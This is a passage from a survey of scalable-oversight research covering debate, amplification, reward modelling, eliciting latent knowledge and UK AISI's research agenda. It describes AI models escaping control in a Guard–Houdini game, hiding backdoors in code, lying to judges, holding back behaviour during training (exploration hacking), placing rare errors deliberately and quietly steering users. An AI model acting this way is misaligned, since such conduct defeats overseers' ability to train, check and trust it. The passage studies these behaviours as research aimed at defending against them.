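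The reader who called the classes an analogy also found the original debate proof more convincing than Hubinger's. The original proof narrows a disagreement until a judge can settle it, which is how people hope debate will work in practice. Hubinger's relies on the model simulating a Turing machine, which nobody expects a trained model to do. This is a good reason to look at how a proof works as well as the class it reaches. The classes are also more useful for ruling methods out than for ranking them. Even perfect imitation cannot solve a problem that is too hard for the person it copies, but the classes for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all include problems far harder than any real computer will solve.

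Later work has weakened some of the assumptions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, in suitable debates, the side with the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computing time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a summary of the work, adds that this holds however much computation the other side uses, and that the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the computation. These results apply when people can judge each step of the AI system's work.

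*How to Avoid Debate*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and offers protocols in which a person questions a single model. Unlike older theorems of this kind, its theorems can cover computations that have to consult an outside source, such as human judgement. They require either that the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the source's replies are wrong, or that the source follows a simple algebraic rule. Human judgement does not obviously meet either condition, so the choice between one model and two depends on which approach's assumptions are easier to satisfy.

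### Measuring whether honesty pays

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 mostly measured how often a judge reached the right answer. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in these experiments did worse with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

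Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to this measure. A judge who believed whatever an AI system said would be very accurate, because present models usually tell the truth on test questions, but would provide no oversight. The comparison with consultancy is also too easy, because it mainly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time.

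They propose measuring how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. In separate runs, the system argues for the true answer and for the false one. If p₁ is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the system argues for it, and p₀ is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the system argues for that, then

agent score difference = log p₁ − log p₀.

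For example, if the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. A difference of zero would mean that lying works as well as honesty. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from different conversations.

Their trial used 100 grade-school mathematics problems with plausible wrong answers written by a language model. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Stronger models, some of which had a calculator, argued before it. The results use a different scoring formula, on which the difference can range from −2 to 2.

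| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides alone | 1.235 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Debate did best, but it improved on the judge alone by only 0.13 to 0.19. Consultancy did much worse than a single argument, which suggests that questioning a persuasive system made this judge easier to mislead.

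Honesty tended to be a bigger advantage for stronger debaters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign for more capable models, though not a guarantee. But the trend was steeper when the judge read just one argument, so it is not evidence for debate in particular. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference. That fits the theory, since extra rounds should help only with problems harder than grade-school arithmetic. Grade-school arithmetic is also unlikely to produce obfuscated arguments.

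The benchmark has other limits. The models lied because the experimenters told them to, and a model that lies for its own reasons may lie differently. The score is an average, so a rare failure with terrible consequences could barely affect it. The trial included neither amplification nor recursive reward modelling, although the researchers released software that lets others add new methods.

Two papers show how much the choice of comparison matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit from debate, and in its version of consultancy the consultant does not have to argue for a wrong answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two models work together on their disagreement. With weaker judges, this method beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. A cooperative method should do well when both models are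 honest, so the result provides little evidence about models that would cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

A method may work well today and fail once the systems under supervision become much more capable than their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how quickly this happens. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each model gets an Elo rating, as in chess, for its skill in each role. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

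p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard whose rating in the game is 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when there is nothing left to learn. A simple counting game fitted this pattern, and they next tested four games closer to real oversight.

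| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated Guard success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge | Judges improve; debaters' ratings stay flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers while eliminating them | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious fault in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
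| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guards improve; Houdinis' ratings stay mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% in the last column is barely better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time. The other three percentages are far lower, but a Guard playing those games at random almost never wins, so the four should not be ranked against each other. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, as one would expect when both sides get better together. On the fourth, neither side's rating changed much.

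Some of the other trends also need careful interpretation. More capable models did better at Backdoor Code because they more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because those backdoors were better hidden. In Wargames, models only talked about escaping, which is much easier than doing it. A third model narrated the story and decided who had won. It made a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma the target of manipulation in 12% of the games, so the results partly reflect that model's habits.

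The percentages in the table account for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues connect this with amplification and recursive reward modelling. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally capable Houdini, both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability, and the target Houdini is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. One step of oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each capability gap is only 200 points, so each step succeeds about 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps give 56% and four give 52%, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the game favours the Houdini instead,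 a single step seems best.

This calculation treats the steps as independent, but in recursive reward modelling an early helper's mistake can affect every later judgement. The experiments tested only one step at a time, so they cannot show how such mistakes add up. The estimates for larger gaps also assume that the fitted lines continue unchanged. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing designs of the same game than for predicting whether people will keep control of a future system. Even if they are accurate, they fall far short of the standards in other industries. For example, US rules require nuclear reactors to have less than one chance in 10,000 a year of core damage.

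### Criteria that conflict

Better measurements would not remove conflicts between the criteria. Hubinger points out that approval-based amplification can produce ideas that no person would have had. This makes it more capable, but also lets it produce bad ideas that sound convincing. A better design might avoid this particular conflict.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that some conflicts remain under any design. It opens with an example in which a user asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, for ways to make a co-worker unhappy, and the model refused. When the user claimed to be the intended victim and asked what tactics to expect, the model gave a list that a bully could use just as well.

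Their main model has a defender and an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed. Both know the rules of their game, but neither may have enough computing power to find the best strategy. An AI system can find it and give advice. The theorem says that three conditions cannot all hold:

- The advice lets the defender work out her best strategy in every game.
- In at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to work out his best strategy.
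- The advice is public, and both players have everything they need to interpret it.

A small example shows why. A guard can protect either a museum, where a theft would mean a loss of 3, or a shop, where the loss would be 1. Her best strategy is to protect the museum three-quarters of the time, because the thief then expects to gain 0.75 wherever he goes. Once he knows which choices are part of her best strategy, he can find his own by making her indifferent between them. If he robs the museum with probability q, she expects to lose 1 − q by protecting the museum and 3q by protecting the shop. These are equal when q is one-quarter. In a game with thousands of choices, the hard part is finding which ones matter. Good advice to the defender reveals which ones do, so the attacker only has to solve some linear equations. The theorem assumes that he can solve these equations and any problem the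 defender can solve.

Any two of the conditions can hold together, at least if the attacker cannot solve every game without help. The AI system can tell only the defender, tell everyone, or say nothing.

The conflict depends on what kind of help the defender needs. Mattsson and colleagues also study players who lack information rather than computing power. One game has four equally likely situations, two in which the defender's choice decides who wins and two in which the attacker's does. Without advice, each player wins half the time, and revealing everything doesn't change the odds. But if the AI system announces the situation only when the defender's choice matters, she wins three-quarters of the time. The attacker hears the announcement too, but can't use it.

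Selective advice can also backfire. In another game, where the players' interests are not completely opposed, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker cannot tell which. Without an AI system, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. A helpful AI system would announce that the defender is strong whenever she is, so the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5. She would be better off if the system could commit in advance to saying nothing.

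The theorem rules out one combination for a framework meant to satisfy every criterion: complete helpfulness to defenders, any protection at all from attackers, and the same advice for everyone. It does not show that alignment conflicts with competitiveness, or that helping someone always helps an attacker equally. It also has little bearing on systems that are slightly less helpful. Complete helpfulness must hold in every game, so a system could avoid the theorem's conclusion by withholding its advice in a single game that the attacker cannot solve alone. Mattsson and colleagues do not calculate how much safety would be gained from a given loss of helpfulness, which is what a designer would most need to know.

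Better training cannot remove the conflict, because the theorem already assumes an AI system that gives perfect advice. Combining debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling would therefore not help, even if all three worked. Giving the system no goals, as in Bengio's Scientist AI, would not help either, because the system in the theorem only answers questions. A framework could instead relax the third condition by checking who the system's users are or by encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it. Checking users takes away some of their privacy, and attackers may learn to pass as defenders. A scorecard that includes helpfulness and harmlessness should therefore also record who can use the system and what information it has about them.

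## Breaking proposals down into shared subproblems

None of the leading proposals is ready to use, so knowing which one compares best does not tell a researcher what to do next. In its May 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out a way to find the missing work. The team takes a proposal, writes down the argument that it would make a system safe, and looks for the steps that nobody can yet support. Each gap becomes a research problem, and the team hopes many of these problems will matter for other proposals too.

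### From a safety argument to a list of problems

The team began with debate. The argument for debate rests on four claims about how well training works, what the game rewards, whether behaviour stays the same in deployment, and how often the system must be right. For each claim, the team lists what would have to be true for it to hold. It then restates the unsupported steps as problems in an established field, such as complexity theory, game theory or cognitive science. Finally, it looks for experts in that field who do not work on alignment, and funds them. These experts can all work at the same time without needing to understand the whole argument.

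For example, a trained debater may argue honestly in every test but lie when a question mentions a particular company. The team calls the search for such inputs "eliciting bad contexts". Interpretability researchers can work on this problem, which is narrower than understanding an entire neural network. Researchers who design the rules of debate can assume that someone else will solve this problem.

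The agenda also argues that the field needs such a list because the most useful problem to work on depends on what everyone else is doing. For instance, a better set of debate rules is of little use until someone can implement it efficiently. These dependencies are hard to see, so researchers tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that the overall argument needs. Wentworth described much the same pattern but blamed funding and a reluctance to face hard problems. A list of the gaps will help researchers who cannot see how the work fits together, but those who avoid hard problems will still pick the easy items.

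For many of the steps, the team wants what it calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process will produce a system with some property, such as honesty, given enough training time, good enough human data and a large enough network. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), a member of the team, presents this as a compromise between testing present models, which can't cover every case, and proving that a particular model behaves well on every input, which seems too hard. Someone must still show separately that real training gets close to the ideal.

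The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for this kind of work. The fund began with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies, and has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups the questions by academic discipline and advises readers to go straight to their own. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and reviewers shortlisted 101. The UK government announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

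The institute chose three projects as examples, and two fit the plan well. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to questions such as what an AI system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training procedure whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict. The third project, LawZero's Scientist AI, fits less well because it is a whole proposal rather than a piece of one.

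The number of applicants suggests that specialists will work on such problems if someone pays them and states the problems in their terms. It is too early to say whether their answers will fit back into a safety argument. The institute planned to take new applications in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year, but that the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

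Pfau hoped that the subproblems would stay the same if another method of scalable oversight replaced debate. This is easy to believe because almost any difficulty sounds general when described loosely. A stricter test is to call a subproblem shared only if at least two proposals need a solution to it and could use the same one without redesign.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Soares doubted that a reporter trained to reveal what a model knows would still work if the model's abilities grew suddenly. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) arises even if those abilities grow slowly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond.

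The system, called the SmartVault, operates machinery too complicated for its owners to follow, so they judge its plans by the results. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a certain series of actions. A model trained on the owners' ratings of such videos learns to judge them as the owners would, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video this model rates highly. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the camera would stop showing what was really in the room, and the owners need to get that information out of it.

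The obvious method, training a reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answers, may not keep it honest on harder ones, because two different reporters would score perfectly in training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The *human simulator* instead answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, and disagree once a plan is clever enough to fool people. If people mislabel even a few of the training cases, the simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

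Christiano and colleagues studied the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce the simulator. They did not think extra cameras and more attentive raters were enough, because a sufficiently capable system might fool those too.

Reward modelling and recursive reward modelling need an honest reporter of what the model knows, because people can rate only what they can see. Amplification needs one if the model knows something that no series of easier questions brings out. The same reporter could serve all three, since the person giving the ratings or answers would consult it. Debate differs because a judge with an honest reporter could often skip the debate.

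The most informative recent results are negative. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) expresses the problem in causal influence diagrams and proves two theorems. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value that the system considers most likely. Suppose an engineer trains a system to say whether pieces of code are correct. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, every system that performs optimally in this training will predict the engineer's verdicts instead of reporting its own view. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, training may still produce such a system. The second result applies to any training method that does not favor one system over another when both perform equally well.

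The second theorem does not establish how likely that outcome is, and it does not rule out methods that look inside a model or favour honest models in some other way. Its proof assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables. ARC had called the mapping between the two descriptions the core difficulty, so the theorem shows that ELK is hard even when that difficulty is removed. *Core assumptions of ELK* argues that any solution needs some overlap between human and machine concepts. If nothing in the predictor corresponded to a diamond as people think of it, there would be no natural way to say which reporter was honest.

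Some researchers are trying to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. One tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text that produced them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes, which are small detectors trained on internal activity, to examine models' denials that they had hidden goals, and used an oracle for a second reading. The paper reports that probes can catch deception that a model never puts into words. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts, so an auditor who relied on such an oracle could miss what the audit was meant to find.

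### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can settle how many primes there are below 16, because Bob can always tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted. It fails on a similar question, though. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says none contains a factor. Both debaters know she is wrong, because a fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But Bob has to choose which range to challenge, and he loses if he chooses wrong. To choose correctly, he would have to find a factor, which is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty.

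Beth Barnes described this failure in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that it arose naturally in experiments, which suggests that debaters may drift towards it in some settings. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that people can judge. For a large program, she would have to document how and why every piece of code works, and debate would lose much of its advantage.

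Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in June 2025, gives Bob a different job. He no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks it down further.
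4. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns a reward when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is larger when the error is larger. In each round except the last, the error is the gap between Bob's estimate for a claim and what his estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, it is the gap between his estimate and the human judgement.

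Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that the argument as a whole fails but that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. Alice cannot show that he is badly wrong about any of them, so she gains very little.

But Bob can also treat a true argument this way. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on all of them, he can still give each a probability of 90% and deny the conclusion. The proof that an honest Alice can win therefore assumes her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε.

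The argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. Even if each subclaim has only a 10% chance of being wrong, one of them could always be wrong, and the conclusion would then always fail. A conclusion that needs only a majority is more stable. If two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. Bob wins when an argument is unstable, so the rules reject some true answers that they cannot distinguish from false ones.

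The main theorem in the June 2025 version had an error because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who then joined the project found and corrected it, and the new version appeared in July 2026. The corrected guarantee still has weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so a false argument may succeed on a particular one. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's. Finally, the limit on the computation he needs contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step, so ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion.

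*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice now states an answer to every subclaim. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, and if it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

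For example, Alice may say that 66 out of 99 papers support a statistical assumption. If most of the papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random. If she had said 50 out of 99, a single error would have overturned the majority, and he would have had to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can instead object that the argument is too fragile.

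If the debate has three levels like this, one run exposes a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/64. After 300 runs the probability is over 99%, and people have judged only 300 claims. Checking every branch would require them to judge 99³ claims, nearly a million. This guarantee holds for each individual question. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make the debaters easier to train.

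Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only question human judges and cannot use knowledge of how they reach their answers. When a conclusion needs all its subclaims, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the new rules save almost nothing compared with checking everything, so long chains of reasoning with no redundancy are still impractical to check.

They got both results by noticing that stability matches fractional block sensitivity, a measure that complexity theorists had already studied for other reasons. UK AISI hopes specialists will make this sort of contribution once someone has stated a problem in their terms.

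### Doing without a truthful debater

These protocols reward honesty, but they still need at least one debater to play honestly. *How to Avoid Debate* removed that assumption for some computations by having a person question a single model, but the person had to do much more work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) reduced that work by letting the person save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, which is impossible with a human witness. The model does not remember the earlier question, so it cannot adjust its next answer to fit the earlier one.

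The method is for computations that consult human judgement many times. It could be used to check hundreds of pages of company records against a list of laws. The model carries out the computation and fixes a complete record of it, including the answers it predicts people would give. The checker then repeatedly rewinds the model to the point where the record was fixed, asks for a small part of the record each time, and compares a random sample of the predicted answers with answers from real people.

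As in *How to Avoid Debate*, the result has to be correct even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. A wrong result therefore means that more than that fraction of the answers are false. If the fraction is 1% and the result is wrong, checking 300 random answers will find a false one about 95% of the time.

Guan and colleagues tested the method using the digit classifier from the first debate experiment as the judge. Their largest computation would have required consulting the judge about 67 million times, while the checker typically consulted it about 76 times. Because the judge was again a program, the experiment measures efficiency, not how the method would work with human judges.

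The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes in storage that the checker does not rewind, which an agent with access to files or the internet could easily do. Someone also has to write out the whole computation in advance, whereas debaters can decide how to divide a question as they go.

Robustness is closely related to stability, and Li and colleagues show that a robust computation always has limited sensitivity. A general way to add redundancy to fragile arguments would therefore help both debate and the single-model methods, and UK AISI lists this among its open problems. The debate protocols themselves are harder to apply to other methods. Amplification and recursive reward modelling also break tasks into parts, so a hidden error in one part can mislead them too, but neither has an opponent who could estimate probabilities or choose what to check.

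### Exploration hacking

A proof about debate applies when the debaters play well, so training has to teach them to do that. A model may be able to prevent this by never trying certain behaviour, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that the model never tries. For example, a debater might know a decisive reply to a certain kind of false argument but never use it. Its score would level off, and its developers would think that training had finished.

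Exploration hacking affects debate, reward modelling and recursive reward modelling, since all three use reinforcement learning. Imitative amplification is less exposed because the person's answers show the model what it should have said, whatever it tried. Scientist AI is similarly protected because it learns from a fixed body of data. A reliable way to detect exploration hacking would work in both debate and recursive reward modelling without changes, so this problem passes the strict test.

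No shared solution exists yet. Researchers can use learning theory to prove that training gets close to the best strategy when the problem is convex, which roughly means that every downhill path leads to the same lowest level. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. The team hopes for more from singular learning theory, a mathematical approach that fits neural networks better, but Pfau said in April 2025 that useful results were still a long way off.

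In the meantime, the agenda proposes experiments. Researchers could train models to hold back and then test which methods prevent it. They could also freeze one debater and continue to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back. This test is weaker if the opponent also holds back, which is a real possibility when both debaters are copies of one model. Finally, researchers could have a trusted model make many attempts at a task and use the best one to estimate how much there was to gain from further exploration.

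A member of the team said in a reply to a comment on the agenda that working through the debate argument had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of inner alignment than before. He found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

### Systematic human error

Debate, amplification and both forms of reward modelling depend on human judgement. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many judgements, but systematic ones do not, and a capable system can look for them. Suppose judges are right about 99% of questions but always overestimate the danger of medicines with unfamiliar names. They would look very reliable on a random sample of questions, but a debater who knew about this weakness could steer many debates towards it.

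Friedl and colleagues' first theorem makes the problem more serious, because mistakes that follow a learnable pattern are the ones that reward a system for predicting its evaluators instead of being honest.

UK AISI's approach assumes less about the judges. It supposes that they are wrong about some small fraction, ε, of the possible questions, without specifying which ones. Under the rules of the debate, the result would be "uncertain" if somebody could reverse the final answer by choosing where those errors fall. This could protect against errors that nobody has identified. But someone still has to justify the value of ε, and if it is too low, people will trust answers they should not.

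The agenda offered this as a starting point for new protocols. The work on robust computations is the closest to a finished result. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests making a computation robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority view. That would correct individual slips, but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

Whether inaccurate human judgement counts as a shared problem depends on the solution. A method that made people's judgements more accurate would help every proposal that uses them, while a rule that stopped a debater from steering towards questions people judge poorly would help only debate.

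### The shift from training to deployment

A system that was honest in training may meet situations in use that training never covered. Even if it doesn't, theoretical guarantees usually still allow errors in a small fraction of cases. In standard theory these errors are random, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they occur. One false answer in ten thousand may do no harm if it is about a restaurant, but could be disastrous if it is about the safety of a virus.

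Every proposal that trains a system and then relies on it needs a solution. This includes Scientist AI, since Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents.

One remedy is to keep training the system during use so that the feedback covers new situations. This reduces errors but cannot rule out a single catastrophic one. For high-stakes uses, the agenda suggests averaging many outputs so that no single one determines the result. This would work better for numerical estimates than for computer programs or plans, which cannot be averaged.

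Pfau also described a version of the problem in which every answer looks good. A research assistant might give sensible advice each time but always steer its users away from one promising direction. This is possible because most requests have a huge number of acceptable answers, and people check only that the one they get is acceptable. The team wants a method to make the choice among acceptable answers random enough that a model cannot use it for some other purpose. Perfect randomness is impractical with so many possible answers, so the team is looking for choices that would at least pass a limited set of tests for randomness.

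*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is in each case. At deployment, developers ask the model to behave as an ideal evaluator would want. This could draw on knowledge the model already has, but no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate correctly.

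Testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 99% chance of missing it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes how the organization now hopes to estimate the rate of such failures from the network's internal structure, without needing to see one. One of the best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network more efficiently than sampling does. This result is an average over many possible settings of the network's weights, and it uses artificial random inputs. Trained models and real users' questions are much harder to handle.

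ARC also gives parts of this work to academics, who extend the method to kinds of computation they know well. Christiano, who has come back to lead ARC, argued in *Returning to ARC* (August 2026) that the safety community undervalues ambitious theory of this kind.

If ARC's method worked, developers could use it to examine a network regardless of how they had trained it, whether by debate, amplification or reward modelling. They would first need a mathematical definition of what counts as a failure, which the ARC researcher considers the most neglected part of the plan.

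### Applying the test

The table compares what four proposals need. The last column says whether one solution could serve at least two of them unchanged.

| Subproblem | Debate | Amplification | Recursive reward modelling | Scientist AI | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | A solution might replace debate | Needed if some knowledge never comes out in the easier questions | Needed | Needed | Yes |
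| Obfuscated arguments | Needed | Similar failure, but no opponent | Similar failure, but no opponent | Not in this form | No, for the present protocols |
| Exploration hacking | Needed | Needed only with reinforcement learning | Needed | Largely avoided | Yes |
| Systematic human error | Needed | Needed | Needed | Less exposed, because it treats statements as evidence | Only if the solution improves the judgements themselves |
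| Shift to deployment | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Yes, for methods that examine any trained network |

Pfau's hope holds up for exploration hacking and some approaches to deployment, but not for obfuscated arguments, the subproblem with the most progress. This is partly because researchers made that progress by redesigning debate itself, and a solution built into the rules of one proposal is hard to move to another. A funder who wants to support several proposals would do better to look first at tools for examining trained models, since those depend least on how the models were trained.

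A "yes" in the last column is also a prediction, since no solution to these shared problems exists yet. One that eventually works may depend on some feature of the proposal it was designed for.

### Too narrow or too broad

One reader of the agenda did not expect debate to succeed, but was glad that it had still led to broadly useful problems. However, the reader thought the listed problems varied greatly in size. Some are theorems about particular forms of debate. Others try to make a vague idea precise, which is possible when the idea is much smaller than the whole alignment problem. Systematic human error seemed too big for that, because every error is systematic in a sufficiently detailed model of people. The reader suggested that researchers would instead have to build up such a concept gradually, or get it from other learned systems.

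The team member who replied accepted these categories and agreed that some of the results should be useful even without debate. For systematic error, he proposed assuming that it affects a small unknown fraction of cases, which limits the errors without having to explain them.

The reader was right that the obfuscation protocols belong to debate. They may still be worth funding for someone who doubts that debate will work, because Li and colleagues' limit shows where debate is bound to fail, which anyone who wants to combine it with another method needs to know. The reply about human error is reasonable for factual questions, which judges can get right or wrong. It is less convincing for questions about what people ought to want, because it is unclear what would count as an error there, and the reader's objection stands for those questions.

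ELK is open to the same objection. Friedl and colleagues stated ELK precisely, but only by assuming that people and the AI system already share a set of concepts. Even so, ELK is smaller than the whole problem. UK AISI notes that an AI system doing alignment research could be perfectly honest and still be wrong, and people would still have to decide what to do with honest answers.

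## Merging two proposals into one training method

If debate and amplification remain separate methods, a fix to the rules of debate does not improve amplification. One way around this, which Hubinger proposed in 2020, is to train a single model with both methods, so that each changes the model the other is training.

### Why these methods invite merging

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are closely related, and each has something another lacks. In an online discussion of the original debate paper, its first author, Geoffrey Irving, argued that debates can be much shorter than the trees of questions that amplification needs. Suppose a family wants to check a year-long trip with four hundred bookings. If a person can combine only two answers at a time, amplification needs nine levels of questions to cover every booking, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm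 of the number of bookings. A debater who knows that the ferry in booking 317 doesn't run on Tuesdays can say so immediately, however long the list is, while a person splitting up the question may never think to ask about that ferry.

Amplification seems to have the advantage of being less adversarial, since a model that learns by imitation isn't rewarded for persuading anyone. Irving said that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on this advantage. If the case for amplification depends on the model having learned by imitation, its proponents can't also claim that every model with a perfect training score would be safe.

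In reply to Irving, Christiano said he expected amplification to combine imitation with reinforcement learning in the long run. Imitating an expert exactly is usually harder than doing the expert's task, and approximate imitation can fail at the task. For example, a robot that roughly copies the movements of someone picking up a glass may not pick up the glass. With reinforcement learning, the model offers two answers and a person picks the better one after asking the model some subquestions.

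This is already very close to debate. The main difference is that in amplification the model answers each subquestion as if it were the main question, while in debate each subanswer supports one of the original answers. Christiano thought debate's main advantage was in choosing which subquestions to train on. If training samples one of the four hundred bookings at random, it will probably miss the faulty ferry, but a debater who can win by exposing the fault will steer the debate towards it.

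Amplification can also turn into reinforcement learning without anyone adding a reward. Christiano gave the example of a person who asks the model to solve a task twice, adds a random candidate solution, and keeps the best of the three. A model that repeatedly imitates the result is learning by trial and error. Christiano warned that this is dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, so developers who want the safety of imitation also have to watch how people split up the questions.

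Jan Leike, the first author of the recursive reward modelling paper, has described that method as a game too. One system proposes a plan, x, and a second names the plan's largest weakness, y. A person then decides whether the plan passes in spite of it, which Leike writes as φ(x, y). The first system wins if the plan passes and the second wins if it fails, so the first needs a plan for which

∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

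is true, meaning that the plan passes whatever weakness the second system names. One exchange in a debate has the same form. Leike noted that in practice the person's judgement need not be a simple pass or fail, that people are more closely involved, and that the work need not be text. The likeness also depends on the second system having the job of finding faults. A helper that only summarises insurance terms gains nothing by attacking the plan.

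### Hubinger's procedure

Hubinger was sceptical about adding reinforcement learning to amplification, but in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* he suggested a way to ease some of his concerns. Debate already produces a reward, which amplification could use. The debaters are copies of Amp(M), which is a person who can consult M, the model being trained.

1. The developers draw a question, such as where a family should go on holiday.
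2. Amp(M) gives an argument, including the answer it supports. The opening argument might be for Alaska.
3. The argument goes into a record, along with a trace of how Amp(M) produced it, so that the other side can inspect the computations.
4. Amp(M) says whether the argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, the other side speaks next and might argue for Bali.
5. When the exchange ends, Amp(M) says whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered arguments were more helpful, and that side wins.
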